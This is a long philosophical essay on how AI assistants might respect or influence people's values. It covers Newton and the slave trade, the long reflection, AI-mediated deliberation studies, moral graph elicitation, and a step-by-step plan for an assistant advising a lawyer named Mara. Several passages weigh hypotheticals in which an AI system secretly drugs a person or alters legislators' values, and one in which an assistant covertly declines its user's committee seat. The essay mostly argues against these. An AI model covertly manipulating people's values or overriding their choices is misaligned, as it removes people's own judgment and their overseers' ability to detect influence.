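Mara's ambition does little harm to other people, so if her assistant waits for her to change, most of the harm falls on her. Some people harm others far more before their values change. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754. He was already a devout Christian, and he later recalled having no scruples about the trade at the time. He left it because of his health. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it, and he supported the campaign for abolition. If an AI system had met Newton in 1752 and predicted all this, waiting for his values to change would have meant leaving captives chained below his deck.

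### Stopping the ship and changing the man

The system could have had Newton's ship impounded, or it could have slipped him a drug that made him hate the trade at once. Mill's exception for preventing harm to others (the harm principle) clearly covers impounding the ship. Once the captives are free, their safety no longer depends on Newton's opinion of slavery.

The harm to the captives justifies stopping the ship, whatever the system predicts its captain will come to value. Stopping it would be just as right if he were going to die believing in slavery. And if the system had predicted that an opponent of the trade would one day profit from it contentedly, nobody would see that as a reason to help him enter it.

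The harm principle limits what force may be used for but not which kinds of force are acceptable, so it leaves open whether the system may also drug Newton. A common further requirement is to use the least invasive means that works. Impounding the ship works, leaves Newton free to argue his case, and is easy to undo if the authorities have made a mistake. A mistaken change to his values would be harder to undo, because Newton would then see no reason to ask for his old values back.

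The case for changing people's values is stronger when nobody can stop them from harming others. In 1752 the slave trade was legal, and most of the officials who could have stopped a ship saw nothing wrong with the trade. British ships carried well over a million more people into slavery before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Suppose an AI system could have secretly altered the legislators' values in 1752, but had no way to stop the ships or persuade anyone. The legislators would have lost some of their autonomy, while the captives were losing their freedom and often their lives. Holding back would have been hard to justify to the captives.

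But these conditions would rarely hold at the same time. A system able to change the values of a whole parliament could probably act against the slave ships directly. It would also have to be right about slavery when most of the people it learned from were wrong. If it had learned its ethics from respectable opinion in 1752, it might have used the same power to change the abolitionists' values instead.

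An AI assistant can also refuse to help. If Mara asked hers to hide a safety report that would ruin a client's case, it could decline without trying to change her values.

### Minimum standards for AI

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, the source of the minimum standards mentioned earlier, Kazeev and Phan base a general approach on limits of this kind. They argue that AI shouldn't simply adopt the values people hold, because many common values harm others. They cite estimates that about 80 percent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An AI system that followed local opinion would endorse the practice wherever most people approved of it.

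Bribery is another of their examples. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see this tolerance of bribery as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, which makes it similar to an adaptive preference. An assistant that helped people arrange informal payments would strengthen the institutions that made those payments necessary.

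They call their minimum standards a "floor". The system's objective is competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so. For example, it could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial. Above the floor, it should adapt to local customs and present a range of reasonable views on questions such as economic growth versus conservation.

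This is quite different from Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which depends on what humanity would want under better conditions. Kazeev and Phan want standards that people can check today without relying on anyone's wishes, by comparing a system's forecasts with events, its advice with results, and its statements with its own internal estimates. They argue that almost any goal requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, so the floor is objective about means and doesn't need a theory of ends. The floor isn't a shortcut, because it makes no claim about anyone's future values. But they also recommend that systems learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences, which requires an idealization procedure.

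One objection is that someone has to choose the floor. Kazeev and Phan consider the charge that their floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment and accept that any defence of it comes from within some tradition. They would publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This would make the choice easier to contest, but someone would still have to decide which challenges succeed.

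A more serious problem is that the floor might have allowed an AI system to help Newton sail. His trade was legal, and an accurate, honest and competent assistant could have plotted his route and estimated how many captives would die on the way. The accuracy requirement would only have stopped it from repeating the falsehoods that traders used to excuse themselves. Kazeev and Phan say that laws can be unjust and that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests would remain. In Newton's case, those limits would have to provide most of the protection, and setting them requires a view about whom an AI system must not help to harm. The same is true of hitting children at home, which remains legal in more than 130 jurisdictions.

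### The long reflection

Whole societies can also need time to revise their values. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to almost nothing. It would then work out what is valuable before doing anything momentous and irreversible, such as settling other star systems. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, quotes Ord's hope that people could "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". Suggested lengths range from centuries to a million years. MacAskill argues for such patience because even careful thinkers have confidently held terrible views. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, and people today may be making similar mistakes.

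MacAskill also considers a shortcut for all of humanity, in which people tell obedient and very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He thinks this would be reckless, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to discover. He would rather have AI systems offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgments. People might hand over more of the decisions gradually, over a very long time.

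Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), took a similar position in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a discussion of ARC's research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. He wrote that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want while keeping their options open. He thought people should decide when and how AI takes part in this, without being forced by competition. Every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad to him.

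Christiano was replying to someone who worried about people who truly want to hurt others and would resist losing that wish, especially once each of them has a powerful AI system. He doesn't say in his reply what should happen to such people. But everyone can have safety as well as time only if somebody restrains those who would harm others, so his position needs something like the harm principle.

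### What a long reflection would cost

Slow deliberation can harm people who are waiting for its result. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Critics worried that the old rules might treat older people unfairly and overlook medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. But the process took 20 years, and patients remained under the old rules until it ended.

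The long reflection wouldn't require people to tolerate present harms in this way. Ord says it would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, and MacAskill expects humanity to deal with problems like poverty along the way. Ord also calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what the future could contain.

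However, people would have to agree on what counts as a present harm. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) suggests starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty and replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plant-based food, but admits that the change in diet might not qualify. Freeing enslaved people wouldn't have qualified in 1752. The harm principle protects only those whom people already recognize as able to be wronged, and a long reflection is partly meant to correct mistakes about who can be wronged.

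It may also be impossible to make the world safe first and settle the big questions later. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *long reflection* reports the criticism that removing nearly all risk of catastrophe would itself require irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and human enhancement. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions.

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection in his essay *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). Ord replies that Hanson attacks a straw man, a ban on all new technology until the reflection is over. Even a narrower ban would need enforcement against any country or company that didn't want to wait. An authority strong enough to enforce it for centuries might not keep the debate about values open.

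### If people reflect badly

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, doubts that more time to think would be enough. He argues that humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad they are. He thinks their morality is, in practice, largely a competition for status that discourages careful thought, and that they are easy to manipulate through flattery and plausible arguments. He proposes a "long self-correction", in which people would try to fix these flaws before building very powerful technologies, though they might not succeed.

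In the discussion that followed, Ord largely agreed with Dai and said the two proposals were parts of the same thing. But Ord is more hopeful, because moral thinking has improved over three thousand years, often when very few people were free to take part. He thinks that if people remove the traps that could permanently halt this progress, they should eventually complete it, and that most traps would develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Dai thinks people might lock in a mistake early, or stop too soon because they are overconfident.

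History only partly supports Ord. Abolition shows that societies can correct a terrible mistake, but people judge past changes by the values those changes gave them. Another commenter suspects that much of the improvement is superficial, since most people say they oppose cruelty to animals and still pay for it.

If people are as bad at philosophy as Dai believes, a shortcut would be risky too. A machine could be better at moral reasoning than they are, but they would have to build it, decide what counts as good moral reasoning and recognize whether the machine had succeeded. They could easily get this wrong and not notice. Dai therefore thinks humans aren't yet fit to build or oversee powerful AI, or to serve as the standard for its values.

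### When people reflect and still disagree

More reflection may not bring people together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions before and after structured discussion. In two of the polls, opinions in the control groups, which didn't deliberate, grew more similar on 97 and 98 percent of questions. Among people who did deliberate, opinions grew more similar on some questions and further apart on others.

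If reflection leaves people with different values, there may be no single process that AI could complete on everyone's behalf. MacAskill suggests that a future civilization might compromise by devoting some of its resources to art and others to pure bliss. This works for values that people can pursue without interfering with others. It wouldn't work for a slaveholder who still accepted slavery after reflection, because giving him a share of the future to run by his values would mean enslaving people. A person's claim to work out their own values need not include a claim to act on all of them.

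### Deliberating faster with AI

AI might shorten the wait by helping people deliberate. With the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler and colleagues discuss, members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the top statements. Members then vote, criticize the winner and receive revised versions.

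In a 2024 study, participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. The system predicts people's preferences, but they can reject the result, so its predictions are much less troubling than the ones Mara's assistant might act on in secret.

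*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. It points out that systems like the Habermas Machine speed up the mediator's work but still require participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Delegation would save that effort, but the participants' values wouldn't develop through the discussion. Another position paper, *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), argues that deliberation is slow because people need time to understand each other and reconsider, and that AI should make it easier for them to get information and take part without doing the reconsidering for them.

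In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested help of this kind on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The table shows how opinions moved on a seven-point scale.

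| | Video | Written reflection | AI-guided reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average change by the end | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The chatbot led people to change their opinions sooner, without noticeably altering the total size or direction of the changes. The discussions that followed were also better than the control group's, by a small to moderate amount (d = 0.31). A language model judged this by scoring each message for qualities such as reasoning and respect. This is the best evidence here that AI can speed up collective change without determining the result. But the changes came only minutes sooner, and they were in opinions about policies, which may reflect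 new beliefs about facts more than new values.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used earlier deliberative polls to judge the influence of ordinary chatbots. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models about one of 12 policy topics or, in the control group, about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average and tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The control group showed no such pattern.

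The chats didn't reproduce every effect of deliberation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank in the original polls but not after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter people more than political opponents do. They also warn against training models to match the polls, because a chatbot might sometimes have a better influence than a poll. A model trained that way would steer people towards a predicted verdict, even if deliberation would have led them to the same one.

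Enríquez and colleagues distinguish finding agreement that people already share from generating it for them. Generated agreement can hide dissent, and they cite research showing that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. The safer systems let participants check whether a summary includes what they said, but this doesn't help people who never had the chance to take part.

A well-run discussion among slave traders in 1752 would have included no captives and probably no opponents of the trade. In Li and colleagues' experiment, AI-guided reflection made no detectable difference to the quality of discussion in groups where nobody disagreed at the start.

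## What help that respects the process looks like

A person thinking alone, like a group in which nobody disagrees, needs someone to raise the questions they have missed. An AI system could do this for Mara and leave any revision of her values to her. Such process-respecting assistance improves the conditions under which people change their values, without aiming at a particular result. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several versions, which differ in how much of the thinking they leave to the person.

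### An adviser and a questioner

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser. A person would tell it her moral principles, and it would gather the relevant facts, apply those principles consistently and recommend what to do. Someone who cares about animal welfare and carbon emissions could ask it what to buy for dinner, and would then decide whether to follow the advice.

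Such an adviser would be good at correcting Mara's mistakes about how to achieve what she values, and it might notice that two of her principles conflict. But it starts from the values she gives it, so if she told it that the partnership matters most, it would help her become a partner.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that this leaves the user too passive. They proposed a Socratic assistant that would ask for her reasons, point out vague terms and faulty inferences, supply facts, and remind her of her limitations, but let her reach the conclusion herself. If Hills is right that people develop moral understanding by practising explanation and inference, the Socratic assistant gives her more of that practice than the adviser does. The difference is smaller if the adviser explains its recommendations and the user argues back.

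### Nudging at scale

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, starts from a dilemma. Life is becoming so complicated that people without AI help may be unable to act effectively, but people who let AI frame all their choices may stop governing themselves, which he calls "autocomplete for life."

Sunstein's main defence of nudging is that it can't be avoided, because every choice comes in some frame. A pension form, for example, must enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose. Koralus replies that many ways of wording a choice produce much the same results, so a frame needn't steer people towards a particular option. He adds that a frame nobody designed differs from one built to produce a result. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their layout "urban planning" wouldn't show that planners are unavoidable.

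His own objection is that people learn less when a default chooses for them, so a default that suits them today can leave them less able to adapt. Default pension plans often put people's savings into index funds, which track the stock market. These may suit most employees now, but they might do badly if privately owned AI companies took over much of the economy, and people who had never had to think about their pensions would be slow to respond. Similarly, if Mara's assistant nudged her into a career that suited her at 39, she might be no better at noticing when it stopped suiting her at 50.

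Personalized nudges bring a further problem. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control, while people who don't need the labels respond more strongly and dislike them. Sunstein suggests that AI could fix this by giving each person a different nudge, but Koralus points out that people could then no longer compare what they had seen and object to it together. If assistants steered one lawyer towards teaching and another towards banking, neither would have any reason to suspect a pattern.

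This argument is strong against a company or government that nudges millions of people through one system, but weaker against an assistant that Mara controls and has told to keep her to her own diet.

As an alternative, Koralus proposes AI agents that help people towards a state he calls erotetic equilibrium. A person's judgment is in this state if she would keep it no matter which of the appropriate questions she considered. He imagines ordering food through an app in a hurry. He would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after an hour's thought. But then the app shows a banner of what is popular in his area, and he orders that for fear of missing out. The banner removed no options and may have been accurate, but it led him to a choice he wouldn't stand by.

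His model for the agent is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a topic and doesn't try to win the student over. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, but the student may answer them differently, and both may end up with views that survive the questioning.

The difficulty is deciding which questions are appropriate. Koralus accepts that nobody can settle this completely, but he expects communities of people who seek the truth together to work out which questions matter. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, needn't ask whether there are even lovelier friends at another table. But Mara belongs to more than one community. Partners at her firm might consider "Would you be happier teaching?" as much of a distraction as the question about other friends, while former lawyers might think she has been avoiding it. Koralus's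 account does support leaving the outcome to her. If she still wants to be a partner after considering both groups' questions, the assistant has no reason to keep asking.

### From a conversation to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built and tested a method called moral graph elicitation. They define a value as a criterion a person uses to make choices that isn't merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

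They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The process then had five steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked the participant what she would pay attention to in responding. If she answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was there to protect. If she got stuck, it could ask about a time when she had lived by the value, or about someone she admired for it.
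2. The chatbot left out criteria that were only means to an end and put the rest on a "values card," with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The participant could edit the card until it was right.
3. GPT-4 looked for cards that might be more or less wise versions of each other. It wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.
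4. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as a possible answer.
5. When a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows and cards together form the moral graph.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, Mara might begin by giving her trainees complete answers because she wants to be helpful. If she realizes that what she cares about is their ability to cope without her, she may start asking what they have tried, and she loses nothing by dropping the old habit.

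To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also counts toward D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals.

Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97 percent arrived at a values card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder." The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Just over 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. Participants also shared the judgment that it is wiser for an assistant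 to help users put their own understanding into words than to hand them a list of diverse viewpoints.

The researchers also checked whether the method would pick out relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy." It rose in the ranking as PageRank took in more judgments, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since it concerns a single value expressed in about 13 of those conversations (22 percent).

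A bigger weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to give another group a story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other. If many people approved of that change too, the arrows would partly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

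They contrast their method with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which in their view treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must infer. Anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace each leading value back to what participants said. They also hope that a superintelligent system could propose new values and arrows for people to check one at a time. This resembles Christiano's small steps, and it works only if people can spot a bad step even when the justification for it is persuasive.

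The graph was meant to guide how a chatbot treats the public. If Mara's assistant looked up her current value and told her that most people consider another one wiser, it would be giving her strangers' verdict. She would gain more from the interview, in which somebody asks what she attends to when she chooses and lets her correct the summary.

### Looking after someone's values

The same three researchers develop the idea further with a larger group in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a record of preferences leaves out too much. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. A system that learned only from Mara's choices couldn't tell which was true of her.

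They propose "value-stewardship agents" that would keep an explicit account of what a user cares about, which she could inspect and dispute. If she told such an agent that she wanted to live healthily, it would find out what she meant, which might be the vitality and joy of moving about, rather than immediately start improving her blood-test results. In Mara's case, it would ask what she wants from the partnership. She might want harder cases, security or her father's respect, and each would call for different help.

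A more ambitious version would use models of moral reasoning to help users make their moral views more robust and clearer. This gives the agent a direction in which to move people, so it comes closer to steering. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to reliably tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation, and describe the whole approach as still mostly theoretical.

They also warn that when a system builds a description of someone's values over a long conversation, it becomes hard to tell what she would have said herself from suggestions she merely accepted. Their warning is about systems that store values as plain text, but it applies to their own agents too, since those would also learn by talking to people. An agent could reduce the problem by marking which words came from the person.

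| Proposal | What goes in | What the system does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial moral adviser | Her moral principles | Gathers facts, applies the principles and recommends an action | Chooses the principles and accepts or rejects the advice |
| Socratic assistant | Her opinion and her reasons for it | Asks questions, supplies facts and checks her logic | Reaches the conclusion |
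| Koralus's truth-seeking agent | Her current view, and questions that communities she has chosen consider important | Raises questions that her view might not survive | Answers them, perhaps differently from the agent |
| Moral graph elicitation | Interviews about what people attend to when they choose | Drafts values cards and stories, and combines people's judgments | Corrects her card and judges which changes are gains |
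| Value-stewardship agent | An account of her values that she can inspect | Asks what she means and checks plans against the account | Corrects the account and makes the decisions |

All five rely mainly on conversation. That suits someone who needs to see what follows from her views, but Mara may need to stand in front of a class before she can tell what teaching would mean to her. An assistant helping her would have to arrange experiences as well as discussions.

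### What developers say they want

The developers of the most widely used assistants have published rules on these matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. One of its lead authors is Joe Carlsmith, whose doubts about idealized preferences came up earlier.

Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to "make decisions about things within their own life and purview." If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. To do this, Claude should draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Anthropic considers flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation corrosive, and paternalism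 and moralizing disrespectful.

Askell and colleagues judge a user's dependence on Claude by whether she would approve of it after thinking it over. A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her programming. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

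Under this test, Claude predicts what a person would approve of after an idealization procedure, so the result can depend on which procedure is used. In the coding example, the choice of procedure matters little because the prediction stays at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, and the user would readily confirm it if Claude asked. It is much harder to predict whether Mara would endorse relying on an assistant to choose her career. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, which seems the right way to handle her case.

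In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. They must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

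Both values count against secretly turning down Mara's committee seat, because she intends to take it and the choice is hers. They give less guidance on whether to mention the forecast. A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what people intend and prefer. An assistant that remembers years of late-night complaints could read them as evidence of what Mara wants, or that she was tired. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mara's case is difficult, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

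These documents state aims, and the companies admit their models can fall short of them. Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their results can't show what difference publication made.

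Measuring the behaviour directly would take longer studies. *Positive Alignment* notes that current tests of whether AI supports human flourishing mostly score single answers. It proposes following people over time to see whether an assistant acts as a scaffold or a crutch. A scaffold helps someone finish a task and builds the skills to do it without help. For Mara, such a study might test whether, after a year with the assistant, she could explain her own career decision and make the next one without it.

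### Who may define flourishing

An assistant that supports someone's flourishing needs some idea of what flourishing is. *Positive Alignment*, a paper written partly by employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that a few companies shouldn't decide this for everyone. It distinguishes "consented guidance," in which a user authorizes a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition," in which somebody else sets those goals for her. One person might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another might want one that reminds her of her long-term aims.

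They would also let communities adapt AI models to their own values, with oversight by many separate bodies. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Companies elsewhere have begun to consult the public. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to have about a thousand people draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with. The company still made the final decisions, and it rejected some of their proposals because of the risks.

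Giving communities more say doesn't always protect the individual. Mara's firm is a kind of community, and it might define a successful life as making partner. The family of the woman who eats last also has a view of what it means for her to flourish. When a choice mainly affects one person, her own view should normally take priority over her community's, and consented guidance is the better standard. It still requires her to consent freely, knowing the alternatives.

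### A conversation plan for Mara

Suppose the assistant has already made its forecast and Mara must answer the firm about the committee seat in six weeks. The assistant could draw on these proposals as follows.

1. It asks before predicting. Ideally, it would have asked Mara when she first set it up whether she wanted forecasts about her life as well as help with her calendar. Since it didn't, it should now tell her, on a quiet morning rather than at midnight: "I used your messages to make a forecast about your career. Would you like to hear it, leave it for later, or have me delete it?"
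2. Before it shows her anything, it offers to talk about what she cares about. It might ask what she was paying attention to on her last good day at work, what she hopes will change when she becomes a partner, and why she keeps volunteering to train associates. It writes a short summary in her own words, which she corrects. Doing this first keeps the forecast from colouring her answers.
3. If she wants the forecast, it gives her the grounds and the uncertainty too. It puts the chance at 90 percent that she would prefer teaching after five more years in law. It bases this on other lawyers' careers and on messages she mostly sent late at night. It doesn't know that she would be glad if she left now, and she might also be glad if the firm promoted her.
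4. It suggests trials that she can undo, in both directions. She could teach an evening class for one term and spend a week following a partner through the dull parts of the job. It offers to introduce her to a lawyer who became a teacher and loves it, one who went back to law, a partner who is happy and a partner who wishes she had left. Each trial has an end date, so that Mara doesn't drift into a new life without deciding to.
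5. It leaves her time. It sends no new arguments unless she asks or the facts change, and it reminds her once, a week before the deadline. If she is still unsure, it can help her ask the firm for longer, or point out that she could resign from the committee later but might never get a second offer.
6. It checks later whether she endorses its influence. After three months and again after a year, it shows her a record of the questions it asked, the people it suggested and the options it left out. She says whether she would want the same help again.

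The third step should also cover conflicts of interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational assistants should owe their users the kind of loyalty that doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients. For example, an assistant that recommends small-business loans should disclose any funding it receives from payday lenders. If the maker of Mara's assistant sold courses to new teachers, Mara would need to know that before hearing the forecast.

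The last step has the weakness of any reflective-endorsement test, since an assistant that had reshaped Mara could count on her approval. To guard against this, she could write down at the start what would count as going too far, such as bringing up teaching when she has asked for a memo. At the later checks, she would compare the record with those limits. She might decide that some of the limits were silly, but she would at least see that her standards had changed. The assistant should also ask about its influence separately from the result, because she could love teaching and still resent how the assistant led her to it.

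Trials take time and money. A security guard on twelve-hour shifts can't spend a term finding out whether he likes teaching. An assistant could still put him in touch with people who have tried it, and look for an employer or a charity that would pay for a shorter trial.

### Questions that push

Asking questions influences people. If the assistant asks Mara what she enjoys about training associates, she will think of the good afternoons, and if it asks what she enjoys about winning, she will think of the courtroom. Even asking both influences her, because it presents her life as a choice between law and teaching, when she might be happier as a judge or with a three-day week. Koralus concedes that questions can manipulate, and he requires the agent to aim at helping the person reach a view she can stand by, but Mara can't see whether the assistant has that aim.

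An assistant's developers could test whether the order of its questions affects users' career choices by randomly varying which career it asks about first. Suppose that among 1,000 lawyers, 30 percent of the 500 who discussed teaching first left the law within two years, compared with 20 percent of the other 500. The order would then account for about 50 departures in the first group. The developers could then let users choose the order and tell them that it matters. The same experiment would show a less scrupulous company how to steer people, which is a reason to have outsiders run it and publish the results.

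Some influence would remain, which is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant with no effect on people's values. The plan requires only that the assistant not choose its questions to steer Mara toward a particular career, and that she be able to review and refuse them. By that standard, open questions that let her bring up the alternatives herself are better than a carefully balanced pair of questions.

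### Forecasts she hasn't asked for

The plan might seem to hold back too much. Mara could fairly feel let down if a friend had strong evidence that she would regret the partnership but waited for her to ask. She can't ask for information she doesn't know exists. Keeping quiet to spare her feelings could also be paternalistic.

For this reason, the plan has the assistant tell Mara that the forecast exists and let her decide whether to hear it. People make similar choices about genetic tests, and some reasonably prefer not to know. But telling her about the forecast hints at its content, since she will guess that the assistant would not have been so careful if it had only good news about the partnership. Asking her during set-up whether she would want to hear such forecasts avoids this, because no forecast exists yet.

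Tsai's worry about early arguments hardly applies to the forecast, since Mara couldn't work out for herself what happened to thousands of other lawyers. If she were about to do something irreversible, such as resigning or signing a ten-year agreement, the assistant should say plainly that it has relevant information and ask again whether she wants it. If the danger were serious, such as a heart condition or a fraud, the assistant should tell her without waiting for permission.

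### People who want an answer

Many people would find this kind of help tiresome. Users often ask assistants for a verdict and tend to approve when they get one. Mara may have thought about her career for years and want a quick, straight opinion. An assistant that answered every question with another question would be treating her as if she hadn't thought about it.

So if Mara asks what the assistant thinks, it should tell her. It might say that it would try teaching for a term before turning anything down, and give its two main reasons. A tutor who conceals an opinion can be useful in a philosophy class, but someone who asks for advice in ordinary life and gets only questions may rightly suspect evasion. The artificial moral adviser is better than the Socratic assistant in this respect. An honest opinion she asked for, with reasons she can check, leaves the decision with her. If she asks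 the assistant to act on her predicted values, it should apply the conditions for a requested shortcut.

Competition makes this objection harder to answer. Koralus wants a marketplace in which agents compete and users choose the ones that suit them. Erickson notes that telling users they are mistaken, or admitting uncertainty, could reduce engagement and satisfaction in the short run. In that market, an assistant that followed the plan might lose customers to one that told them what to do with their lives. Regulators could require every assistant to disclose its conflicts of interest and record its influence, but they could hardly ban quick answers. A developer who believes Mara would be better off with the slower assistant would have to persuade her to choose it.
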